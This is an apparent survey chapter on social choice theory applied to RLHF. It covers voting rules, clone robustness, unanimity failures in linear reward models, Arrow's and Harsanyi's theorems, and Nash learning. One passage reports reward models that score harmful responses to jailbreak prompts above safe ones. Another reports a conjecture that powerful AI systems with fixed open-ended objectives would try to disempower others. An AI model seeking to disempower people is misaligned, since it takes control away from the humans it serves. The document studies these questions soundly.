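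Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the harm with a hypothetical assistant that helps students apply to university. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose that each mention of the grant costs 80% of users one unit of utility and gives the other 20% 100 units. Mentioning it raises average utility by 19.2 units, but 80% of users prefer answers without it, so training teaches the assistant to leave it out. A rule's *distortion* measures how large such a loss of total utility can get. Giving more weight to intense preferences would help here, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

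The researchers also measured hidden context in a real dataset, Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Some of its annotators were instructed to choose the more helpful of two responses and others the less harmful one, but a reward model trained on all the data gets no information about which instruction applied. The researchers trained one model on the helpfulness data, one on the harmlessness data, and one on both. They then tested whether each model scored a harmful response above a safe one on *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into misbehaving.

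| Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Agrees with annotators on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The combined model scores the harmful response higher in a quarter of cases. These responses are often very helpful, in that they do what the user asked, and that helpfulness makes up for the harm in the pooled score. The test measures only the reward model's scores, not how often a chatbot trained on them would produce harmful responses.

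As a remedy, the researchers fitted a distribution of scores to each answer instead of a single score. A wide distribution suggests that something unrecorded is dividing the annotators. In one version, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the mixture without anyone labelling it. Another version, when it scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, ranked the harmful response higher in only 13.4% of cases, with 66.2% agreement on helpfulness.

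Judging answers by their worst scores is a choice about whose preferences count. It nearly gives a veto to any small group that hates an answer. That seems right when the answer gives instructions for committing a crime, but in the example it would count strongly against P, which 40 people rank last.

### Taking a majority vote first

Many developers ask several annotators about each pair and fit the reward model only to the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues report that developers of prominent deployments discard the minority's choices deliberately, to remove what they regard as noise.

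After this step, P always beats H and R in the example data, and H always beats R. The theorem still holds, but it now applies to the new labels, so an answer's Borda score is the share of its majority contests that it wins. P scores 1, H scores 0.5 and R scores 0. Ranking answers by this score is *Copeland's rule*, which always puts a Condorcet winner first. A rule called maximal lotteries also chooses the Condorcet winner when there is one, and otherwise chooses at random among the strongest options.

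The same 100 people, with the same opinions, now get an assistant that gives plain verdicts. That result is defensible because a majority prefers P to each alternative. But Copeland's rule ignores the size of a majority, so P's 60 to 40 win over H counts as much as H's 100 to 0 win over R, and the data no longer include the 40 people's view of P. The step also needs several annotators for each pair. If only one person judges a pair, her choice is the majority, and the fit follows Borda's rule again.

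### Near-duplicate answers

Borda scores depend on which answers are being compared. P beats H by 60 to 40 when they are the only options, but H wins when R is added, even though nobody has changed their mind about P or H. This violates the economist Kenneth Arrow's independence condition. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) describes the condition as saying that the social preference between two options should depend only on individual preferences between those two.

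Now replace R, which is a different answer from H, with H′, which makes the same points as H in slightly clumsier words. Everyone prefers H to H′. The 60 still prefer P to both H and H′, and the 40 prefer both to P. H′ takes R's place in every ranking, so the scores are again 0.7 for H, 0.6 for P and 0.2 for H′, and H wins only because a worse version of it was added.

This reversal requires people to notice that H′ is worse. If they chose between the hedges at random, each hedge would score 0.45 and P would keep its lead. But duplicates that nobody can tell apart can also change the winner. When the options are P, H and R, H leads. If we add three rewordings of P that people find exactly as good as the original, H faces four opponents that each beat it by 60 to 40 and one that it always beats. Its score drops to 0.52, while P and its rewordings each score 0.54.

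Language models often produce such duplicates. Developers usually sample the candidate answers from a model, and Halpern and colleagues observe that these samples tend to cluster around a few kinds of answer, each worded in many ways. The number of wordings depends on how the answers were sampled and may have little to do with what anyone wants.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, turned this into a formal requirement. Adding an answer that is close enough to an existing one should give the two nearly equal scores and should barely move any of the old scores. They proved that the standard fit fails the requirement, and proposed a weighted version that meets it:

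$$\mathcal{L}_w(r) = -\sum_{y \neq z} w(y)\,w(z)\,p(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)$$

They also include a weighted penalty on large scores. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to $y$ than to any other candidate. In their example, the space is a square of area 1 with candidates at three of its corners. Two of the corners have a weight of 0.375 each, and the one between them has 0.25. If a near-copy appears 0.1 away from one of the heavier corners, the original and the copy have a combined weight of 0.42, so the copy takes most of its weight from the original.

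This works as intended with four indistinguishable plain verdicts. If they share a third of the space, and H and R have a third each, H leads, as it did when there was only one P. But it doesn't fix the example with H′, where H still wins if P has half the space and each hedge has a quarter. The guarantee assumes that people's rewards differ only slightly between similar answers, so that they choose between near-duplicates almost at random. In this example, though, all 100 people reliably pick H over H′.

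To test the method, Procaccia and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of Paris and play three kinds of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard fit, descriptions about romance scored highest at first, but descriptions about art overtook them when near-duplicates were added. Under the weighted fit, the scores hardly changed. The researchers built this example to show the problem and say it is not evidence of how common the problem is.

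The developer still has to decide what counts as similar. The weights depend on the region of possible answers, the measure of distance, and the *embedding*, which represents each answer as a point in space. An embedding based mainly on wording might put an honest hedge next to an evasive one, so the two would share a weight, even though Anthropic praises the first and condemns the second in its constitution.

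### Unanimous preferences

So far, each answer's score could be set independently. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so it computes the score from an answer's features. This limits the rankings it can produce. Suppose the only feature is how much opinion an answer contains, with 0 for R, 1 for H and 2 for P, and the score is that number times a single weight. The model can rank P first and R last, or the reverse, but it cannot rank H first. Fitting the model to the 100 people's comparisons gives a positive weight, so P ranks first. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy, 2026) uses three evenly spaced points like these to show that such a model can produce only two of the six possible orders.

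Restricted models can also violate the *Pareto condition*, or unanimity, which requires the aggregate to prefer one option to another if everyone does. The Bradley–Terry fit satisfies this condition when each answer's score can vary freely. If everyone prefers H to R, then anyone who prefers R to some third answer also prefers H to it, so H has the higher Borda score. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that the condition is no longer guaranteed when the score is linear, meaning a weighted sum of fixed features.

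Their proof starts from three answers with two features each. Call the features opinion and clarity, and suppose that 60 people value both equally while the other 40 simply want less opinion:

| Answer | Opinion | Clarity | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The groups split 60 to 40 on all three pairs. Because A beats B by the same margin as B beats C, the best fit puts B's score exactly halfway between the other two. Moving from C to B adds one unit of opinion and one of clarity, while moving from B to A adds only one unit of opinion. Both steps raise the score by the same amount, so the model must give clarity a weight of zero, even though 60 people want it and nobody objects to it.

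We can add a near-copy of each answer, making the copy of C very slightly less opinionated and clearer by twice that amount. All 100 people prefer this copy to C. For the 60, the added clarity outweighs the lost opinion, and the 40 like that it is less opinionated. If the difference is small enough, the extra comparisons hardly change the fitted weights, so the model's scores still depend almost entirely on how opinionated an answer is, and it scores the copy below C.

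Ge and colleagues prove that the same violation of unanimity occurs for a broad class of convex training losses, including Bradley–Terry. Nasipuri and colleagues found a wrong value in the published proof, but the theorem still holds with the correct value. Taking majority votes first doesn't prevent the violation, since any linear rule that uses only the winner of each majority contest must also violate unanimity in some cases.

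Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that unanimity can still fail with a more flexible model, whether the score is a polynomial of any fixed degree or comes from a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. They explain that disagreement between people stops the scores from growing without limit, so comparisons compete for limited influence on the model. Training favors the comparisons that reduce the loss most, which are those between very different answers or of a kind that appears often in the data. A unanimous preference between two similar answers therefore has little effect on the outcome.

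These theorems show only that failures exist for some arrangement of answers and people. The two answers that everyone ranks the same way in the proof are also nearly identical, so ranking them wrongly may do little harm, and large groups are seldom unanimous about anything. Halpern and colleagues reply that unanimity is the strongest signal of consensus that data can contain, and that every standard voting rule respects it. Hollender and Kraiczy think respecting unanimity matters most when the "voters" are a handful of written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. One response will often be better by all three principles, and a reward model that scores the other response higher is then hard to defend.

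Researchers have tried several repairs. Ge and colleagues designed a rule that fills the ranking from the top in Copeland order, accepting an answer only if some linear score can place it there without violating unanimity. The rule works if a linear score can represent each person's ranking, but real people's rankings may not meet that condition. Hollender and Kraiczy keep the ordinary training loss and change the data. If the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space equally and all have the same length, a linear model respects unanimity under suitable assumptions, though it can still contradict a consistent set of majority preferences. No real dataset is that regular, but a developer could get closer by choosing or reweighting comparisons.

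Nasipuri and colleagues instead let each answer's score deviate from the linear formula and look for the smallest total deviation that satisfies unanimity and as many majority preferences as possible. The deviations apply only to answers in the dataset, so the developer has to discard them before scoring anything new. A second version of the method therefore also penalizes the linear part for the comparisons it gets wrong. On a dataset of real people's judgments, the resulting linear model did modestly better than a linear Bradley–Terry fit, with 16.12% fewer violations of unanimous and majority preferences combined.

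### From scores to behaviour

The reward model's scores affect users only through the policy. With the RLHF objective given earlier, in which $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from the reference policy, the ideal result of training is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

Because the scores are in an exponent, a small difference between them can have a large effect. In the example, the fitted score for H is only 0.31 above the score for P. If the reference policy gives all three answers equally often, the assistant trained at $\beta = 1$ hedges 51% of the time, gives a plain verdict 38% of the time and refuses 11% of the time. With the same opinions and reward model but $\beta = 0.1$, it hedges about 95% of the time, gives a plain verdict less than 5% of the time and practically never refuses.

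Researchers call this narrowing *preference collapse*. Halpern and colleagues cite a series of studies in which optimizing against a reward made models' answers less varied or amplified majority views. The policy amplifies whichever answer the reward ranks first. In the example, that is the compromise, which Borda ranked first even though it was the first choice of only 40 people. Some narrowing is the purpose of training, which is meant to make bad answers rarer. But on a question where reasonable people differ, narrowing makes the model almost always give the top-ranked answer, even when the ranking was close and debatable.

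The narrowing can also affect the next round of data. Suppose the developer samples new answers from the assistant, which now hedges 95% of the time, and asks the same 100 people to compare them. The sample no longer contains refusals (R), so hedges (H) no longer gain from beating them. Most of the answers are hedges, and if people find these equally good, a typical hedge wins about half of its comparisons. A plain verdict (P) wins about 60%, so the second reward model would rank P first.

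## What the impossibility theorems rule out

Both voting rules in the last section had unwelcome properties. Under Borda's rule, an extra answer could change the winner, and Copeland's rule ignored the size of the majorities. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that every rule based on rankings fails at least one of a short list of reasonable requirements.

### Arrow's theorem

The simplest rule is to compare answers two at a time and follow the majority. That works for the 100 people in the example, who collectively rank a plain verdict (P) above a hedge (H) and a hedge above a refusal (R). But suppose 25 of the 60 who liked P best change their minds. They now think that a hedge is the worst of both worlds, and that refusing is best:

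| People | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | P | H | R |
| 40 | H | R | P |
| 25 | R | P | H |

P still beats H by 60 to 40, H beats R by 75 to 25, and R beats P by 65 to 35. The majority preference forms a cycle, although every individual ranking is coherent. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. A reward model cannot represent one, because it gives each answer a number, and numbers always have an order.

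Arrow asked whether any other procedure would do better. He fixed the options and the people, and looked for a procedure that turns their rankings into a collective ranking, whatever those rankings turn out to be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the procedure works for every combination of individual rankings.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
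- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With three or more options, no procedure meets all five.

One proof of Arrow's theorem assumes that a procedure meets all the conditions other than non-dictatorship and shows that it must have a dictator. A group is *decisive* if the collective ranking agrees with it whenever all its members prefer one option to another. By the Pareto condition, the whole population is decisive. The proof then finds smaller and smaller decisive groups until only one person, the dictator, is left.

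The proof first shows that a group that gets its way on one pair of options gets its way on every pair. Suppose a group gets its way on A over B when everyone else prefers B to A. Let the group rank A above B above C, and let everyone else rank B above both A and C. The collective ranking puts A above B, because the group gets its way, and B above C, because everyone agrees, so it must put A above C. The others may rank A and C in either order, and by independence the collective ranking of A and C depends only on how people rank those two. The group therefore gets its way on A over C whatever the others prefer. Repeating the argument covers every other pair.

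Suppose we split a decisive group in two and use the rankings that produced the cycle above. One part ranks the options A, B, C, the other part B, C, A, and everyone outside the group C, A, B. The whole group prefers B to C, so the collective ranking puts B above C. If it also puts A above C, the first part has prevailed alone, because nobody else prefers A to C. Otherwise C is at least level with A, so B is above A, and only the second part prefers B to A. In both cases a smaller group has prevailed over everyone else on one pair, so it is decisive on every pair. We can keep splitting until the group has one member, who is a dictator.

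Pairwise majority voting meets every condition except social ordering. Borda's rule violates independence. In the last section, P overtook H when 21 of the 60 moved R above H in their reported rankings, even though nobody changed their ranking of P against H. Copeland's rule also violates independence, because it counts an option's wins against all the others.

How much a rule loses by giving up independence is debatable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it surprising how little has been written to justify the condition. The political scientist Gerry Mackie objects that the "irrelevant" alternatives are often relevant. In the American presidential election of 2000, for example, independence would forbid using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to rank Al Gore against George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot. Someone who puts eight answers between P and H probably cares more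 about the difference than someone who ranks P and H next to each other, and Borda's rule uses this evidence. But the evidence is weak for a language model, because the answers in between depend on what the developer happened to sample.

### Strategic voting

One argument for independence is that rules without it tend to reward dishonesty. The 21 people who moved R above H, for example, got their first choice by lying. Borda reportedly answered this objection by saying that his scheme was intended for honest people. Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, who had proposed similar schemes centuries earlier, recommended that voters swear an oath to tell the truth.

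Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem extends beyond Borda. If a rule accepts all rankings, picks a single winner without using chance, and allows at least three options to win, then either it is a dictatorship or, in some situation, a person can get a result she prefers by misreporting her ranking.

The theorem guarantees only that such situations exist. In the original example, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie, because P beats both other answers with 60 votes no matter how the other 40 voters vote, and the 60 who voted for P already get their first choice.

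### The claim that universal alignment is impossible

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, uses such theorems to argue that RLHF cannot align an AI system with everyone. He infers from Arrow's theorem that there is no unique voting rule for training a system democratically, so two developers with equally representative annotators could produce differently aligned models. The conclusion is correct, but it doesn't depend on Arrow's theorem, since the Borda and Copeland rules disagree about the 100 people. Mishra recommends that developers publish the voting rule they use. That would be useful regardless of the theorem, particularly if some developers don't realize they are using a voting rule.

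His stronger claim rests on a theorem the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970. Sen thought people should decide some matters for themselves, such as the colour of their own walls. He proved that no procedure that accepts all rankings can both respect unanimous preferences and give at least two people the final say over one private matter each.

Sen's example involves a prude, his lewd neighbour and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his neighbour read it. The neighbour would most like the prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If the prude decides about his own reading, nobody reading it ranks above the prude reading it. If the neighbour decides about his own reading, the neighbour reading it ranks above nobody reading it. But both men prefer the prude reading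 it to the neighbour reading it, so the three rankings form a cycle.

Mishra concludes that a democratically trained model will always violate some users' private preferences, and that developers should build models for particular groups instead. He adapts Sen's example to two annotators judging statements about a political party. One prefers a neutral statement, then "fascist", then "not fascist". The other prefers "not fascist", then the neutral statement, then "fascist". These rankings do not produce the conflict, because the model can output "not fascist", which respects the private preferences Mishra wants to protect, and there is no statement that both annotators prefer to it.

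Sen's theorem is sound despite the faulty illustration, but it is weaker than Mishra's conclusion. It shows that no procedure avoids the conflict for every possible set of preferences, but a real population's preferences may not produce it. The conflict also requires people to care about one another's private choices and the procedure to count those preferences. A developer could let users configure their own assistants and ignore what other people want those assistants to say, but this would sometimes override a unanimous preference. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether the objections of the 40 to other people's assistants should count.

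Both theorems apply to parliaments as much as to RLHF. Neither rules out universal alignment if that means finding a compromise that people can accept. Giving everyone everything they want is impossible as soon as two people want different defaults, but no theorem is needed to show that.

### Restricting preferences, using chance and collecting grades

The cycle appeared only after 25 people changed their minds. The original rankings had no cycle because they were *single-peaked*. With the answers ordered by how much opinion they contain (P, H, R), each of the 100 people had a favourite point on the line and liked answers less the further they were from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters and single-peaked preferences, majority voting always produces a ranking. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, when voters are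 ordered by where their favourites fall on the line. With an even number of voters, ties can cause trouble, but adding a "phantom" voter with a fixed ranking avoids this. In the example, the two middle voters both favour P, so P wins. The new rankings of the 25 were not single-peaked because they put H, the middle answer, last.

Choosing the median favourite also avoids the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. Someone who wants less opinion than the median voter gains nothing by exaggerating, because this leaves the median unchanged, and pretending to want more than the median voter can only move the result away from what she wants. But the method works only if everyone orders the answers along the same line. Real answers also differ in length, tone and accuracy, and people who agree on how to order answers by how much opinion they contain may still disagree about which of these differences matter.

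Requiring the collective ranking to be transitive only for strict preferences, and not for ties, helps less. Gibbard showed that, if Arrow's other conditions hold, each member of some group then has a veto, so the collective prefers one option to another only if every member of the group does. If all 100 people belong to the group, the only remaining collective preference is for H over R, and the developer still has to choose between P and H.

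The developer could also pick one of the 100 people at random and follow her ranking, which would give P a 60% chance and H a 40% chance. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's ranking matters only if she is picked. In 1977 Gibbard proved that such lotteries, possibly with unequal chances for different people, are the only rules immune to strategic voting that never pick an option when everyone prefers another. Language models already choose their outputs with some randomness, so a developer could implement this. But the lottery never chooses an answer that is everyone's second choice, even if it would be a good compromise. And if one of the 100 people wants the assistant to help with a crime, she has a 1% chance of getting her way.

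Developers can also collect more than rankings. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki proposed that voters grade each option, for example as excellent, good or poor. Ranking options by their median grade can satisfy Arrow's conditions, restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged in a 2012 interview that his theorem doesn't cover this kind of voting. The method depends on "good" meaning roughly the same to everyone. If people set very different thresholds for each grade, the grades contain no more usable information than rankings, and a similar impossibility result applies.

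Even with a shared vocabulary, the median can ignore the 40's grades. If the 60 all agree on each answer's grade, that grade is the median. P then wins as long as they grade it higher than H, even if they barely mind a hedge. Weighing a large loss for the 40 against a small gain for the 60 requires numbers that can be added together.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi derived a formula for combining such numbers. His theorem has three assumptions:

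- Every person's preferences over gambles satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and so do the collective preferences.
- If every person is indifferent between two gambles, so is the collective. This is a version of the Pareto condition.
- Everyone, including whoever makes the collective decision, assigns the same probabilities to events.

If these hold, the collective utility $U$ is a weighted sum of the individual utilities $u_i$, plus a constant:

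$$U(x) = c + \sum_i w_i\,u_i(x)$$

By the Pareto condition, collective utility can depend only on individuals' utilities. If a fair coin decides between two outcomes, each person's expected utility is halfway between her utilities for those outcomes, and the collective utility must also be halfway between its two values. The same reasoning applies to mixtures with other probabilities, so collective utility must be a linear function of individuals' utilities.

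Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, notes that this version of the Pareto condition allows negative weights, so if everyone but a sociopath is indifferent, the collective may prefer whatever the sociopath dislikes. Stronger versions make the weights positive.

The result still holds approximately if the Pareto condition holds only approximately. Nascimento (2026), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, considers a decision-maker who may choose against a unanimous preference, but only when the two options differ by at most $\epsilon$ on her own utility scale. Her utility function is then within $\epsilon/2$ of some weighted sum. On a scale from 0 to 1 with an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the difference is at most 0.05.

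Applying the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to a collective is more controversial than applying them to an individual. Suppose two patients need the same kidney and have equal claims to it, so the collective is indifferent about who receives it. The independence axiom then requires it to be indifferent between giving the kidney directly to one of them and tossing a coin. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is better because it gives both people a chance. A defender can answer that the fairness of the procedure is part of the outcome, but then the utilities have to include that fairness.

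The assumption of shared probabilities also matters. Suppose two people both want the assistant to give plain verdicts about the death penalty. One wants abolition and is 90% sure the verdicts will bring it about. The other wants to keep the death penalty and is 90% sure the verdicts will preserve it. Each assigns a utility of 1 to getting the law they want, 0 to the opposite and 0.8 to a hedged answer. Both therefore prefer plain verdicts, which have an expected utility of 0.9 for each of them. But if they shared the same probability of abolition, whatever it was, their expected utilities would add up to 1 for plain verdicts and 1.6 for hedging. They agree only because at least one of them is badly mistaken about the consequences.

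*Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl, 2020) describes what happens if the Pareto condition applies even to agreements that depend on differences in belief. Philippe Mongin proved in 1995 that the collective preferences must then match one individual's, unless everyone has the same beliefs or the same utility function. One solution is to require the collective to follow unanimous preferences only when those preferences don't depend on differences in belief. Bargaining models instead keep people's different beliefs and let the weight given to each person change over time.

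### Comparing utilities between people

Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights open, and rankings cannot supply them. Here are two ways that the 100 people in the original example might feel about the answers. Each cell gives the utilities of P, H and R in that order:

| Case | Each of the 60 | Each of the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 60 care more | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92, 0.46, 0.36 |
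| The 40 care more | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60, 0.94, 0.20 |

Each person ranks the answers the same way in both cases, but average utility favours P in one and H in the other. A rule that uses only the rankings has to treat the two cases identically, so it will choose the answer with the lower average utility in at least one of them.

Which option has the highest average also depends on how people's utilities are put on a common scale. In the second case, multiplying the utilities of the 60 by ten makes them 10, 9 and 0. Those 60 people would still make the same choices, even between gambles, because a utility function has no natural unit. But the averages are now 6.0 for P and 5.8 for H, so P wins. Any multiplier above about 6.7 has this effect.

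Questioning each person more carefully wouldn't solve this problem. For the 40, utilities of 0.8, 1 and 0.9 are 0, 1 and 0.5 on a compressed scale, so these people would accept exactly the same gambles in both cases. The claim that they care less in the first case is a comparison with other people, and observing their choices between gambles can't test it. Sen showed that the distances between one person's utilities are therefore not enough to escape Arrow's impossibility. They must also be comparable with other people's.

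Arrow thought that comparing different people's well-being made no sense. People make such comparisons constantly, for instance when they give up a seat to someone who looks exhausted, but these judgments are difficult to turn into measurements. Card and Smith (2020), in *On Consequentialism and Fairness*, point out that people differ in their dispositions and in how they describe themselves, so two people who report the same well-being may not be equally well off. They add that a sum of well-being cannot distinguish an equal distribution from a very unequal one with the same total.

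A common solution is *relative utilitarianism*, which rescales each person's utilities to run from 0 for the worst outcome to 1 for the best and then adds them up. Brandl gives conditions under which this is the only acceptable way to combine utilities, with people's beliefs averaged separately. One of these conditions is a weaker version of Arrow's independence condition, and Brandl uses an example to argue for the change. Suppose two people each give their favourite option a utility of 1 and the other's favourite 0, and both give a third option the same utility between 0 and 1. It seems reasonable to rank the third option last if that utility is close to 0 and first if it is close to 1, but Arrow's condition requires the same collective ranking in both cases.

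Like the rescaling for the heart transplant policy, this one ignores how much each person has at stake. In the case where the 60 care more, it stretches the utilities of the 40 for P, H and R to 0, 1 and 0.5, which lowers P's score from 0.92 to 0.60 while H's stays at 0.46. The developer can also change the winner by adding an answer that nobody wants. 
Suppose the new answer contains invented facts. The 60 consider it as far below a refusal as a refusal is below P, and the 40 dislike it exactly as much as P. The utilities of the 60 for P, H and R then become 1, 0.55 and 0.5, those of the 40 don't change, and H beats P by 0.73 to 0.60.

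Once someone has chosen a scale for people's utilities, maximizing total welfare can be computationally easy. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that it is a linear optimization problem, which standard software solves well, when those utilities are weighted sums of an outcome's features. The comparisons that developers collect for RLHF can't provide that scale, because the Bradley–Terry scores fitted to them don't measure the strength of even one person's preferences.

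### When moral principles conflict

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suspects that Arrow's theorem may not apply to AI systems, since they might be able to compare people's preferences. He is more concerned about theorems from population ethics, which studies how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Learning more about people's preferences wouldn't help with these, because the moral principles themselves are inconsistent with one another.

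One of the simplest impossibility theorems is by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. We can illustrate it with a million people who all have a welfare of 100, where anything above 0 is a life worth living.

1. Raise those people to 101 and add a billion others with a welfare of 1. This helps everyone who already exists and adds only lives worth living, so it doesn't make things worse.
2. Now give everyone a welfare of 2. The total is higher and nobody is worse off than anyone else, so this is at least as good.
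3. Raise everyone to 3. All of them benefit, so this is better.

It follows that a huge population whose lives are barely worth living is better than the original million. But many people believe that some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population whose lives are barely worth living, however large. Each of these four principles is plausible, but no complete ranking of outcomes satisfies all of them.

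Few AI systems decide how many people will exist, but Eckersley thinks systems for allocating medical resources, assessing criminal defendants or controlling weapons already face related trade-offs. He also expects similar conflicts between values such as freedom, knowledge and fairness. Learning an objective from human feedback doesn't avoid these conflicts if the result is still a complete ranking, because the people giving the feedback hold the same conflicting principles.

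He therefore recommends that systems in high-stakes settings have uncertain objectives. One such objective is a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of outcomes undecided, as with the stakeholder who had no preference between P and H. At least two of the principles in a cycle must then be uncertain, because if only one were, the others would imply the opposite ranking by transitivity.

The other version assigns probabilities to complete rankings. Every complete ranking violates at least one principle in the cycle, so the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 1. With $n$ principles, at least one is therefore violated with probability $1/n$ or more, which is 25% for Arrhenius's four.

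A system that is uncertain which ranking is right must still choose an action. Suppose it gives a probability of one third to each of the rankings A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. It then gives a probability of two thirds to each of three claims: that A is better than B, that B is better than C, and that C is better than A. If it always moves to the option that is probably better, it will cycle through all three, as Condorcet's voters do. Eckersley suggests that a system could take the action most likely to be best and ask a person whenever the lead is small. This avoids the cycle by leaving the hardest cases to a person, who faces the same conflict.

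He also conjectures that powerful systems with open-ended objectives and no uncertainty about them will nearly always try to disempower others, and that systems with uncertain objectives mostly won't. He doesn't prove either claim, and much depends on how the system uses its uncertainty. A system that maximizes an average of several utility functions, weighted by their probabilities, is still maximizing one function with complete confidence.

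### People who differ in patience

Harsanyi's weighted sum has another difficulty when a system makes a series of decisions. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies rewards by a *discount factor* for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81% of its value. But people differ in patience. Pitis gives the example of a household robot working for a couple, and sees no reason to assume both partners discount the future equally.

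He shows what can go wrong with an agent that has two objectives, work and play, and does one of them at each step. Play gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5. Work gives a reward of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two discounted totals gives these values:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play once, then work forever | 3.20 |
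| Play twice, then work forever | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow the agent faces the same choice with the same objectives, so it puts off work again. It ends up playing forever, which is the worst plan in the table.

Pitis proves that the problem is general. It arises whenever people may have different discount factors and the collective preferences must satisfy Harsanyi's conditions and stay consistent over time, meaning that the agent's preferences about tomorrow don't change when tomorrow comes. To represent such preferences, the reward must depend on what has already happened as well as on the current situation and action.

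The repair in this example is simply to multiply each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each step. After one round of play, the weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Working from now on is worth 2.70, and playing once more first is worth 2.68, so the agent starts work as planned. It needs to store only one extra number for each objective.

But if the two objectives belonged to two people, the patient person's weight would grow by a factor of 1.8 relative to the other's at each step. After ten steps, the patient person would count more than 350 times as much. Both may have accepted this at the start, but preferences change, and people who arrive later never agreed to it. Pitis proposes a compromise in which old weights gradually lose influence. In a simulation where preferences shifted towards occasional play over ten steps, he replaced 2% of the accumulated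 weights with current ones at each step. The plan was worth 3.198 out of a possible 3.200 to the original decision-maker, and the agent eventually adopted the new preferences.

### Preferences taken as given

All of these results about combining people's preferences assume that someone has already encoded those preferences correctly. Arrow assumed that each person has a complete ranking, which excludes the stakeholder who couldn't rank P against H. Harsanyi assumed that each person has a utility function, and Pitis added a discount factor. Their theorems describe what a procedure can do with these inputs, however the developer obtained them.

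Suppose that 15 of the 60 actually prefer H to P but ticked P because it appeared first on the screen. Most people then prefer H, by 55 to 45. Majority voting on the reported rankings would still choose P, by 60 to 40, without producing a cycle, overriding a unanimous preference or letting one person dictate the result.

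## Alternative aggregation rules and what each gives up

Researchers have proposed replacing the standard way of fitting a reward model in RLHF with rules that do without scores, ask people for more information, protect whoever fares worst, train several models, or discourage people from lying about their preferences. To compare these rules, we assume for now that people report their preferences accurately.

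### Maximal lotteries and Nash learning

A reward model puts answers in order, so it cannot represent a cycle. A *maximal lottery* can, because it gives each answer a probability instead of a score. Suppose people rank three answers like this:

| Share of people | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

A beats B by 65% to 35%, a margin of 0.3. B beats C by 0.5, and C beats A by 0.2. In a game based on these margins, two players each choose probabilities for the three answers and use them to draw one at random. Each player's payoff is the margin by which her answer beats her opponent's. The maximal lottery is the set of probabilities that no opponent can beat on average.

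In a three-way cycle, each answer's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two, which gives A 0.5, B 0.2 and C 0.3. An opponent who always plays A loses by 0.2 against C and wins by 0.3 against B, for an average payoff of $0.2 \times 0.3 - 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0$. Always playing B or C does no better. For the earlier cycle among a plain verdict (P), a hedge (H) and a refusal (R), the same calculation gives P 0.5, H 0.3 and R 0.2.

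*Nash learning from human feedback* plays this game with whole policies. It takes in the same comparisons as RLHF, but uses them to predict which of two answers a random person would prefer. It then looks for the policy with the best worst case against any other policy:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers an answer from $\pi$ to an answer from $\pi'$. Developers can't list every possible answer, so they approximate the solution through self-play, in which the policy competes against versions of itself. As in RLHF, a penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

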